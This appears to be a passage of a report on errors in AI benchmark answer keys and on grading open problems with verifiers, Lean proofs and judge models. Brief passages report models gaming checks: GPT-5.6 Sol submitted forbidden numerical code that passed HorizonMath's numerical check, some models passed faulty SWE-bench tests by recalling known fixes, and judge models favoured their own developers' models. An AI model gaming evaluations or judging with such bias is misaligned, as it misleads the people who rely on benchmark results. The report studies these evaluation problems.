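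On either reading, most keys in these sets are still right, and the effect on a model's total score is modest. GPT-4o-mini lost about 4.5 percentage points on TruthfulQA for giving current answers, and 0.4 on TriviaQA. Still, a 4.5-point loss could easily change the order of two similar models. The loss also grows as models improve, because a model must be able to give the current answer before it can lose points for doing so. TAG was positive in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set, meaning that the model's answers agreed more with the current facts than with the key.

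Correcting an answer key doesn't help much if the rest of the item is outdated. Each BoolQ question comes with a Wikipedia passage. GPT-4o-mini's TAG was 4.44% without the passage but fell to −14.89% with it, because the model followed the outdated text. A tester who corrected only the keys would mark models wrong for following the passage they were given.

The same method would probably miss most questions whose answer key is "unknown". Jiang and colleagues told Qwen that a question with no specific factual answer isn't time-sensitive, and before November 2026 "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" closely fit that description. A search like this one can re-check such questions only if somebody lists them separately.

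### Keys that were wrong from the start

Dates and timelines don't help when an entry was wrong from the start. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from experts, in four tiers of difficulty, the last at research level. Early on, second reviews of a random sample suggested that about 1 problem in 20 had an error. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, which seemed cautious because the group knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. Then an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice of 11 May 2026 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June, after human review. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the group corrected 135 of the 350 problems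 and removed another 12, or 42% in total.

The effect on scores was large. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro set a record on the old version, with 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists the same model at 82.46% and 58.54% on the new version. Removing bad problems explains little of the gain, since only five were removed from Tiers 1–3. Most of it must have come from corrected problems or from differences between the two runs.

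The old version also made models look as if they were reaching a limit. In Tiers 1–3, 128 of the 300 problems were faulty. If a right answer to a faulty problem was never marked correct, a perfect model would have scored about 57%. By October 2025, models had between them solved 57% of FrontierMath's problems at least once, and Epoch AI estimated that about 20% were out of reach for the models of the time. Many of those problems probably had the wrong answer in the key.

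Something similar happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks in which a model fixes a bug in real software. The key is a set of tests that the corrected software must pass. OpenAI built it in 2024 to remove bad tasks from an older set, and three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later review of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description didn't mention, so a working fix that used a different name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked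 for features that the description didn't include, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, and the real share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%. Some models passed faulty tests, apparently by remembering the original fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set instead of repairing it, because correcting the tests wouldn't have removed the solutions from the models' training data.

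Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects, has been corrected twice. Its makers first paid people to report errors, and in April 2025 they removed every error correctly reported and finalized the set at 2,500 questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* describes the models' scores as similar before and after. Zhai and colleagues later reviewed all 2,500. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the explanation, and several leading models tried the question eight times. A second group of experts then made the final decision, accepting 668 items without changes. Two independent teams proposed corrections for items that looked repairable, and experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised items. The other 689 remained "uncertain".

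These numbers make the exam look worse than it was, because some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. The scores give a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 percentage points on the whole set and 38.04 on the items with a revised question or answer. These items make up about 26% of the text-only questions on which the models were tested, if scores on the other items didn't change. Most of the other models' gains imply nearly the same share. Hardly any of the faults came from new discoveries. In every subject, the most common fault in an answer was that it was incorrect.

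Auditors can also make mistakes. One exam question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words that the main model accepts or rejects. The question asked what share of words the main model should accept if the two models are the same. The original key was "less than 1", because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right for the algorithm in theory. But an engineer who tested this could well see slightly less than 1, as the original key said. It might have been better to withdraw the question or add it to the uncertain ones.

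### What repair does to scores

Correcting answer keys takes a lot of work. OpenAI's audit needed at least 828 individual reviews to cover 28% of one test. AI can now do much of the search for errors, as it did for FrontierMath, whose corrected version came a month after the first notice. Letting AI rewrite the keys unsupervised is riskier. At Jiang and colleagues' accuracy of 89.52%, replacing the keys to all of the roughly 1,900 time-sensitive questions would leave about 200 wrong. They intend their program for measuring decay, not for routine updates.

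A corrected key also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. GPT-5.4 Pro's original score on FrontierMath was 50%, 37 points below the 87% that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored in June, but on the same version the two models differ by less than five points. The usual remedy is to number the versions, keep the old ones available and score older models again. Epoch AI did all three, although it re-scored only "a selection of notable models", according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the rankings on the two versions were similar, so conclusions about which model was better mostly still held, although conclusions about how good the models were had to be revised.

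A model is easier to re-score when the error was in the grading than when it was in the question. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two corrections from January 2026. In one problem, the grading program was wrong, so Epoch re-graded the stored responses, and five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gained a mark. In the other, the question itself was wrong, so the old responses were useless and Epoch had to run the models again. It did so only for models that had scored over 10%, and two of them solved the corrected problem. A weaker model might have solved it too, but with 48 problems in the set, it would have gained only about two percentage points. When an "unknown" key goes out of date, the question stays the same, so testers only need to re-grade the old responses, provided they have kept them.

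The more serious worry is that audits favour the models whose answers prompt them. If auditors check only the items on which model A disagrees with the key, A gains a mark whenever it turns out to be right. But they don't check the items on which A made the same mistake as the key, so A keeps marks it should lose, and models that answered those items correctly are still marked wrong. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from its own model's failures, so it could find tests that rejected good solutions but was unlikely to find tests that accepted bad ones.

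The results so far don't show much favouritism. Zhai and colleagues all work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points on the corrected exam, while the other models gained between 7.8 and 11.5. On the full set, the seven models in the main results kept their order, except that the correction broke a tie. On the revised items alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first. OpenAI funds FrontierMath and has exclusive access to many of its problems and solutions, and *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, by the commentator abvx, reports that GPT-5.5 "reportedly" found many of the errors. But Anthropic's model got the top score on the corrected version. These results don't rule out a bias of a point or two. Auditors can reduce any such bias by checking every item, as Zhai and colleagues did, or by also checking a random sample of items on which the models agree with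 the key. They can also hide from the experts which model gave which answer.

No schedule of checks can remove the delay between solving an open question and updating its answer key. On 19 November 2026, a careful tester would have confirmed "unknown" as the right entry for the Riemann hypothesis, and the Claude that had helped to prove it would have lost the mark for answering "yes". Re-grading its stored response a few days later would restore the mark, but would not undo the effect on a model already trained using the old mark.

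## Checking answers with programs and proof checkers

This delay arises because somebody has to update the answer key after a discovery. For some open questions, a tester can instead write a program that accepts any correct solution, including one that nobody has found yet. The key then never has to list the answer as "unknown", and a model that solves the problem can get credit the same day.

### Easy to check, hard to find

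This works when checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Hadamard matrices are a good example. They are square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. This one has order 4, meaning that it has four rows:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Rows 2 and 3, for instance, agree in the first and last positions and differ in the middle two. For order $n$, the condition is $HH^T = nI$, which means that multiplying two rows entry by entry and adding the products gives $n$ for a row with itself and 0 for two different rows.

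Orders above 2 have to be multiples of 4, and mathematicians conjecture that an example exists for every multiple of 4. For about twenty years, the smallest order without a known example was 668. There are $2^{446{,}224}$ ways to fill a grid of that size, far too many to try, but a computer can check any one grid in seconds by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows.

In August 2026 Alpöge posted a Hadamard matrix of order 668 on X, crediting two other people and Claude. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, suggests having an AI write 20 lines of Python to check it, and did so on a phone. Nechita also concedes that the matrix gives almost no clue to how the team found it. This doesn't affect grading, but it makes the idea harder for mathematicians to use elsewhere.

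### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI built a test entirely from problems like this. Its *FrontierMath* pilot, announced in early 2026, had 14 unsolved problems, and the set had grown to 50 by the end of July. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board of three (Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik) checked that they were interesting enough. For the pilot, the proposers guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need for a 50% chance of solving each one. Their guesses ranged from a few weeks to ten years.

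Each problem comes with its own verifier. Some verifiers are simple, such as one that checks a whole-number solution to an equation, while others run specialised mathematical software. One problem was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the group M23. A computer can quickly work out the symmetries of a given polynomial, but no known search method could find one with these symmetries.

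Some verifiers accept strong evidence instead of a complete solution. If a problem asks for a construction that works for every whole number, the model submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for brute-force search. Success suggests that the algorithm works in general, although no program can test infinitely many cases.

Epoch AI tests each verifier on variants of the problem that have known solutions, and both people and AI models review the code, according to its *About FrontierMath*. These checks should catch a verifier that rejects a familiar kind of solution, but they are less likely to catch one that would reject a correct solution of an unexpected form.

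GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve the known variants in the pilot, but they showed little promise on the open problems. Sometimes they recognised that a problem was open and gave up, which would have earned full marks under an answer key that listed "unknown" as the correct answer.

Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers, and as of the July launch only OpenAI had bought it. A company with a verifier can test thousands of candidate answers. This is harmless if the verifier confirms a complete solution, because any answer that passes is right. But if it only checks for strong evidence, more tries mean more chances for a wrong answer to pass through a loophole. A mathematician therefore has to confirm each solution before Epoch AI adds it to the main chart.

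### Why there is no percentage score

Verifiers can often check only one of the two possible answers to an open question. A program can confirm that a grid is a Hadamard matrix, but if no Hadamard matrix of some order existed, it would reject every grid, and a model that proved this would get no credit from the verifier. Epoch AI would update the entry by hand once mathematicians accepted the proof.

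Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% and probably less than 40% of its problems can't be solved in the form it asks for, because the requested object either doesn't exist or is too large to check. The estimate combines very rough guesses about each problem. If the true share were 40%, a perfect model would solve 30 of 50 problems, or 60%, and nobody would know that it had solved every solvable problem.

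A percentage would also be hard to compare over time. Epoch AI retires a problem once somebody solves it, because later models could look up the solution. A model released next year will therefore face only the problems that earlier models and mathematicians failed to solve. Instead of scoring models, Epoch AI lists the solved problems and sorts all of them into four levels of importance, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". The list shows what AI can do, but it is a poor way to compare two models.

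### Retired, dropped and relabelled problems

A test like this needs maintenance even though it has no answers to correct. Epoch AI's change log includes several repairs to the problems and verifiers. On 31 July 2026 the group dropped two problems because their verifiers wouldn't detect correct solutions reliably enough. One was to find a surface with many singular points. The other was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be untied by passing the string through itself once, and it was rated a potential breakthrough in the pilot. In September the group dropped a third problem because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough to check.

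Epoch AI also dropped two problems for lack of interest, which is more awkward because both have AI-generated solutions. One was a conjecture about hypergraphs that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 but failed to prove. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve it, and that three other models could then solve it at least some of the time. Brian planned to publish the solution. Epoch AI removed the problem on 31 July because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough. The other problem, whose solution is on its page, was removed in March.

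Both decisions may be right, since a solution can show that a problem was easier or less interesting than it looked. But unsolved problems don't get the same scrutiny. If a tester drops uninteresting problems mainly after AI has solved them, the record will understate what AI has done. Epoch AI anticipated this kind of problem and rated problems conservatively, because downgrading one after it was solved would be disappointing.

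A verifier also can't show whether people or AI deserve the credit for an answer. On 11 August Epoch AI marked the M23 problem as solved by humans, although the team had used AI. The rule at the time required the core ideas to be unambiguously the AI's, and one team member had said that the boundary between human and AI reasoning wasn't clear. The next day, Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, because the announcement credited three people and Claude and nobody had yet reported a large human contribution to the ideas. Both decisions depended heavily on how the solvers described their own work, so a team that says little about its methods could get a more flattering label than one that explains them carefully.

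On 16 September the group added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but didn't solve autonomously. It suggests treating these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. The old policy counted them as human solutions, so a chart of AI's successes could rise in September because of the policy change alone.

### Proofs and disproofs in Lean

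Many open questions ask for a proof rather than an object. In his commentary on the Open Problems set, Bloom hoped that somebody would curate a similar list of conjectures written in Lean. He then made one himself, FrontierMath Erdős, by choosing the 68 conjectures he thought most interesting and difficult from his website. The site lists 1,217 problems posed or popularised by Erdős, of which 652 were open in August 2026. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

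For each conjecture, the model must prove either it or its negation. A model can therefore earn a mark by disproving a false conjecture, and a task is impossible only if the conjecture is independent of Lean's axioms.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe how the grading works. The model writes its proof in one isolated environment, and a program called Comparator checks it in another. Comparator accepts the proof only if:

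- the theorem is identical to the stored conjecture or its negation, including the definitions it depends on;
- the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms;
- Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step, accepts the whole proof when it runs again from scratch.

These conditions block some obvious ways to cheat, such as adding the conjecture as an axiom or redefining "prime" so that the statement becomes trivial.

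Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none. The Astra run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution.

The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. Across all its attempts it solved five conjectures at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000:

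| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Luck seems to have had little effect on the official score of two. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300, and every solution to the other three problems cost more than that. The $300 limit mattered much more than luck. Astra also disproved problem 1 during the official run, before OpenAI had published the model's prices, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because the cost turned out to be $405.

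The two disproofs are also examples of answers that Lean can grade and a verifier can't. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is about sets of $n$ positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as the powers of two 1, 2, 4, …, $2^{n-1}$. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra proved that the largest number can be as small a fraction of $2^n$ as you like. A program can check any one set, but no single set can rule out every possible fraction.

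Problem 74 is about networks of points joined by lines. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours to give joined points different colours, even if every finite part of it were very close to needing only two. Astra proved that if the finite parts are close enough, three colours are always sufficient. If the task had been to construct the network Erdős expected, no answer could have passed.

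Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. These solutions don't count toward any model's score because they didn't follow the protocol. But they show that a low score, such as the 3% at $300 per problem, is weak evidence of what a company can achieve with its strongest model and a larger budget.

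### OEIS Open and HorizonMath

Models do much better on less famous conjectures. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested them on 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Tsoukalas and colleagues had earlier used Google's Gemini to choose the conjectures and write them in Lean. With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 solved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 22%. Tsoukalas and colleagues' more elaborate system, AlphaProof Nexus, had solved 44.

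Claude Fable 5 solved 44% of a random sample of 100 of these conjectures, with a budget of $200 for each. It solved none of the Erdős problems with $300 for each. Both tests require Lean proofs, so the gap must come mostly from the choice of problems. Gemini had instructions to avoid famous conjectures, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the full set. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. Many may have been open mainly because few people had tried them.

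HorizonMath, a set of 113 problems from *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026), uses verifiers instead of Lean. Ten of the problems already had solutions and served as a check on the models. Most of the others ask for an exact formula for a number that people can only compute approximately. Some ask for an object that nobody has found or an improvement on a published record.

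One of these numbers is an integral from physics, about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro gave the formula

$$I_0 = \frac{\Gamma(1/4)^2}{8\sqrt{\pi}} + \frac{\Gamma(3/4)^2}{\sqrt{\pi}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions. The verifier computes the formula's value and compares it with the integral, usually to 20 digits. The prompt shows at most five significant figures, so a formula fitted only to those would have roughly one chance in $10^{15}$ of matching the remaining fifteen. That is excellent evidence, but it isn't a proof. (For this integral, Wang and colleagues also give a derivation.)

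A model can match all 20 digits without finding a formula by submitting code that computes the integral numerically. To prevent this, HorizonMath uses a language model as a judge to check each answer for forbidden methods. The judge rejected 50 answers that GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, had gotten past the numerical check. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only about ten problems in that setup, so its score would have been several times too high without the judge. But the judge can make mistakes, a risk that Lean-based tests avoid because they don't rely on a judge model.

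The best result was 13 of 113, by GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting. Seven of these were problems with known solutions and six were new. Experts confirmed the six new solutions. The table below leaves out the ten solved problems:

| Test | Open problems | What the model must submit | Best result in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HorizonMath | 103 | a formula or object | 6 (6%) |
| OEIS Open | 492 | a Lean proof or disproof | 147 (30%) |
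| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | a Lean proof or disproof | 2 (3%) |

These percentages are useful only for comparing models on the same test with the same budget. Someone could report that AI solves 3% or 30% of open problems, depending on which test they chose.

### What the checkers miss

The usual complaint about verifiers is that they favour questions about concrete objects. Epoch AI accepts this and adds that AI may be especially good at such questions, so success on them would overstate its ability on other questions. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Romik predicted that for at least the next year, AI's breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and mostly concern counterexamples or rare objects. The Riemann proof, which came months later, is about 17 million lines long and establishes a general statement. So the bias is a limitation of the tests and no longer a good guide to what AI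 can do.

Lean removes much of this bias, but a model may find a correct argument and still fail to write it in a form that Lean accepts. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its argument took 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't contain, as Epoch AI explains. A human reader would accept a citation of that theorem, but the Lean version had to include its proof. The Erdős scores may therefore greatly understate the models' mathematical ability.

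Models are getting better at writing proofs of known theorems in Lean. Faisal (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 49 of 56 research-level tasks of this kind. In one task, it found a new route that avoided three theorems missing from the library. As this skill improves, a failure on the Erdős set will more often mean that the model couldn't find a proof at all. But even a perfect translator would still have to write 1.2 million lines.

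Lean also can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. When OpenAI announced ten Lean-checked results in August, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that somebody still has to confirm that each statement matches the open problem. This can be hard to confirm. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an Erdős problem that uses the word "density", which has several meanings in number theory. An AI agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third, so a one-word answer key for that problem would be wrong however carefully the tester maintained it.

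In the Erdős set, 50 statements came from a public library and AI wrote the other 18, which Bloom then reviewed. Adamczewski used the OEIS statements unchanged and expects some to be wrong. When he rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's proofs with Comparator, Comparator rejected solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect and accepted solutions to two others that the first checker had lacked the resources to finish checking. The total fell from 147 to 144. This is reassuring about the proofs, but Comparator can't detect when a well-formed statement expresses the wrong conjecture. A faulty statement is often easier to settle than the intended one, so these errors probably raise scores.

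A rule that accepts only a full proof or disproof also gives no credit for partial progress. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros satisfy it, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Claude also wrote a proof that a computer could check. The Erdős rule would give no credit for this result, or for a proof that one open conjecture implies another famous one, although mathematicians might value such a proof highly.

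A tester can give credit for such results by making them separate problems. HorizonMath does this for records. An answer passes if it beats the published one, and larger improvements rank higher. Epoch AI's Open Problems set also includes records, but marks a problem as solved after the first improvement, however small. With a target of 41.6%, a proof for 41.7% of the zeros would have earned the same mark as Claude's proof for 67.2%.

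### Proving or disproving the Riemann hypothesis

If a verifier had graded the Riemann item by checking objects, it could have accepted only a counterexample, which is a nontrivial zero whose real part isn't 1/2. If the hypothesis is true, no such zero exists, and no model could ever have passed. Epoch AI excluded this task from its Open Problems set because mathematicians expected that there was no counterexample to find.

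In Lean, the item becomes "Prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis." "Yes", "no" and "unknown" all score zero, before and after November 2026. A lucky guess can no longer be mistaken for a discovery, but a model that admits ignorance gets the same score as one that bluffs. A tester who cares about honesty would need to score it separately, for example by also asking the model whether it has a proof.

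The proof by Alpöge and Claude would have passed on the evening of 20 November, as soon as the checkers finished, without anyone correcting an answer key. The next day, the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) still described the result as a claim. Under Epoch AI's current labels, it would probably count as a "human + AI" solution.

Even a model that had worked out the whole argument would almost certainly have failed under the Erdős protocol, because $300 spread over 17 million lines of Lean is less than 0.002 cents per line.

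## Judging answers with experts and other models

Verifiers and Lean don't help with many unanswered questions. In October 2022, somebody asked on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, for the title of a half-remembered book about an X-shaped alien the size of a continent. In December, somebody else asked what specification language IBM had used internally in the 1980s. Both questions are still labelled "Unsolved" in *All Questions* on Stanford's UQ website.

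No program can check an answer to either question, so an expert or another language model has to read the answer and weigh the evidence. Under this view, most open questions should be judged this way. Unlike Lean, these judges can give credit for a proof in ordinary mathematical prose or for solving part of a problem, but they can be wrong.

### From 3 million questions to 500

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites. Simple rules kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old, had no answers at all, and had enough views and votes to suggest that people cared about them. GPT-4o then tried to answer each question. Another model, o4-mini, checked that the question was clear, solvable in principle and objective. It also estimated the chance that GPT-4o's answer was right and the chance that an expert could solve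 the question. Questions stayed in if the first estimate was at most 40% and the second at most 70%, which left 7,685. Human reviewers chose the final 500, although for many sites they took the questions with the most votes.

A question can be unanswered on Stack Exchange without being open. Somebody who worked at IBM in the 1980s probably knows the name of that language but has never seen the question. The mathematics questions are closer to being open. One of the most popular, in UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, asks for the largest possible volume of a polyhedron whose edges have a total length of one. Nie and colleagues accept that somebody may have solved a question elsewhere, but say a correct answer would still be useful to the person who asked.

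### Testing judges where the answers are known

Before trusting a judge model on unsolved questions, a tester needs to know how often its verdicts are right, which can't be measured without known answers. Nie and colleagues therefore tested their judges on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, without showing the judges the answer key. Five models each wrote 100 answers for the judges to assess, and 65 of the 500 were right.

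The best judges used a pipeline of three checks. Each judge first worked out what question the answer seemed to respond to and compared it with the real question, to catch answers that didn't address it. The judge then looked for errors of fact, arithmetic and logic, and finally decided whether the answer was correct and complete. It made each check three times and rejected the answer if any check failed once. In the strictest version, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each ran the whole pipeline, and an answer passed only if both accepted it.

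Two measures matter for a judge:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{right answers passed}}{\text{all answers passed}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{right answers passed}}{\text{all right answers}}.$$

Precision matters more here, because experts have to read whatever passes. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

| Judge | Answers passed | Right answers among them | Precision | Recall |
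|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 445 | 59 | 13.3% | 90.8% |
| o3, simple prompt | 246 | 51 | 20.7% | 78.5% |
| o3, pipeline with three repeats | 71 | 22 | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| o3, pipeline with five repeats | 61 | 16 | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, both pipelines | 40 | 16 | 40.0% | 24.6% |

When Claude judged answers with a simple prompt, 13.3% of those it passed were right, only slightly more than the 13.0% of all answers that were right. The pipelines did much better, but the best one still passed 24 wrong answers along with 16 right ones, and it rejected the other 49 right answers. Making a judge stricter doesn't reliably help. With five repeats instead of three, o3 rejected more right answers and its precision fell.

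The best judge was correct in 85.4% of its 500 verdicts, but a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 87%. The same problem weakens the main argument for using judge models, which is that checking an answer is easier than finding one. As evidence for this argument, Nie and colleagues report that o3 answered only about 20% of such questions correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy. Most of those answers were wrong, so rejecting all of them would have been more accurate than o3 was. The pipelines provide better evidence, because they raised precision well above the 13% that accepting every answer would give.

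The judges may be slightly better than these numbers suggest. Zhai and colleagues later revised the question or the answer in about a quarter of the exam's text-only items, so a few of the 24 "wrong" answers may have been right.

### When almost every answer is wrong

The 40% precision applies only to a set in which 13% of the answers are right. On unsolved questions the share is probably much lower, and precision falls with it. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are right before judging. The best judge passed 16 of 65 right answers, a rate of $r = 24.6\%$, and 24 of 435 wrong ones, a rate of $f = 5.5\%$. Then

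$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With $\pi = 13\%$, this gives the 40% that Nie and colleagues measured. If $\pi$ is 1% and the judge's error rates stay the same, it gives about 4%. In a set of 500 answers, five would then be right and 495 wrong, and the judge would pass about one right answer and 27 wrong ones.

The share is even lower for a famous problem. If one in a thousand claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis were valid, this judge's approval would raise the chance that a given proof was valid from 0.1% to about 0.4%.

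This calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same on harder questions. Nie and colleagues found similar patterns on 30 Stack Exchange questions, but that is a small sample, and people had already answered those questions. A correct answer to an unsolved question may use an unfamiliar argument, which could make a judge more likely to reject it.

A human check supports the pessimistic reading. For 144 of the 500 unsolved questions, at least one model's answer passed the pipeline. People examined 91 of these questions and found right answers to 10, or 11%. If the judge's error rates were about the same as on the exam, only 3% or 4% of the answers it judged would have been right. The wrong answers often cited references that don't exist, which the judge failed to detect. UQ also has a subset of 25 questions that attracted unusual interest on Stack Exchange. Four answers to these passed,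 and the three that experts checked were all wrong.

### Judges that favour related models

Judge models make random errors, which would affect all models about equally, but they also make errors that favour some models over others. With simple prompts, Gemini overrated its own answers much more than those of other models, OpenAI's models overrated one another's answers, and Claude overrated all models' answers. The o3 pipeline removed most of this bias.

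The bias can change which model comes first. Nie and colleagues ranked several models with six judges of different quality, and Gemini, o3, o4-mini and o3-mini each ranked first under at least one judge. The strongest judge put the models in the correct order, but a tester can identify that judge only by using questions with known answers. Nie and colleagues therefore advise against ranking models by judge verdicts alone.

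A newer test, *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), uses judge verdicts as its main results. It contains 82 open problems from research papers, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics, ranging from the Goldbach conjecture of 1742 to questions that researchers raised in 2025. Seven models had up to 12 hours for each problem, without web access. Four judge models then reviewed every submission without a reference solution. Each judge listed what a full solution would have to establish, then checked the assumptions, the decisive steps and any computations. The judges were instructed not to fill in missing steps themselves.

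GPT-6 Astra did best under every judge, but its solve rate ranged from 11.0% to 18.3%. The table gives the number of submissions that each judge accepted as complete solutions:

| Models that wrote the submissions | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Kimi K3 as judge | GLM-5.3 as judge | Qwen3.8-Max as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| Both OpenAI models (Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol) | 22 | 19 | 14 | 14 |
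| The five other models | 8 | 26 | 24 | 22 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the only OpenAI model among the four judges, gave OpenAI's models higher scores than the other judges did and gave other developers' models by far the lowest. It may be biased towards OpenAI's models. It may also be the best judge, having recognised valid arguments by Astra that the others failed to follow and caught errors in weaker submissions that the others missed. To tell which explanation is right, experts would have to read the submissions on which the judges disagree, because the verdicts alone are not enough.

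Counting a solution as correct only when all four judges accept it is safer, and would give Astra eight correct solutions and a solve rate of 9.8%. But judges with similar training may make the same mistake. Kimi K3 had a similar problem as a solver when it wrote one program for a counting problem and a second, brute-force program to check it. The two agreed because both used the same incorrect convention, and only a separate mathematical identity exposed the error. Li and colleagues say that their judges may share errors too, and they call for a blinded expert review of a sample. *QEDBench* (2026), a test that uses university-level proofs, adds to the case for expert review by describing standard judge-model methods as correlating poorly with expert judgment.

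### Credit for partial progress

OpenProblemBench also gives credit to models that don't finish a problem. A judge calls a submission "partial" if it establishes at least one relevant result beyond what the problem statement supplied, and then grades the progress:

- Trivial progress is an easy special case or a direct use of a standard method.
- Nontrivial progress removes part of the difficulty, for example with an improved bound or a proof for a meaningful family of cases.
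- A breakthrough resolves a central obstacle and substantially changes the work that remains.

One problem concerns networks in which every point has the same even number of lines, $d$. It involves counting the ways to put an arrow on each line so that every point has as many arrows coming in as going out. Linus Pauling proposed an estimate for the logarithm of this count divided by the number of points. The open question was whether the estimate's error vanishes as $d$ grows, however large the network is. Astra proved a bound on the error that doesn't depend on the size of the network, and all four judges accepted this as a solution. Qwen3.8-Max proved the result only for networks that aren't too large compared with $d$. The Qwen judge graded this as nontrivial progress, which seems fair.

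Under these definitions, Claude's 67.2% result on the zeta function's zeros would probably have earned the same grade, because it improved a known bound.

These grades depend on the judge even more than the solve rates do. Among Kimi K3's submissions that fell short of a solution, the share with at least nontrivial progress ranged from 56% to 90%, depending on the judge. A tester could therefore substantially change the reported progress by choosing a different judge.

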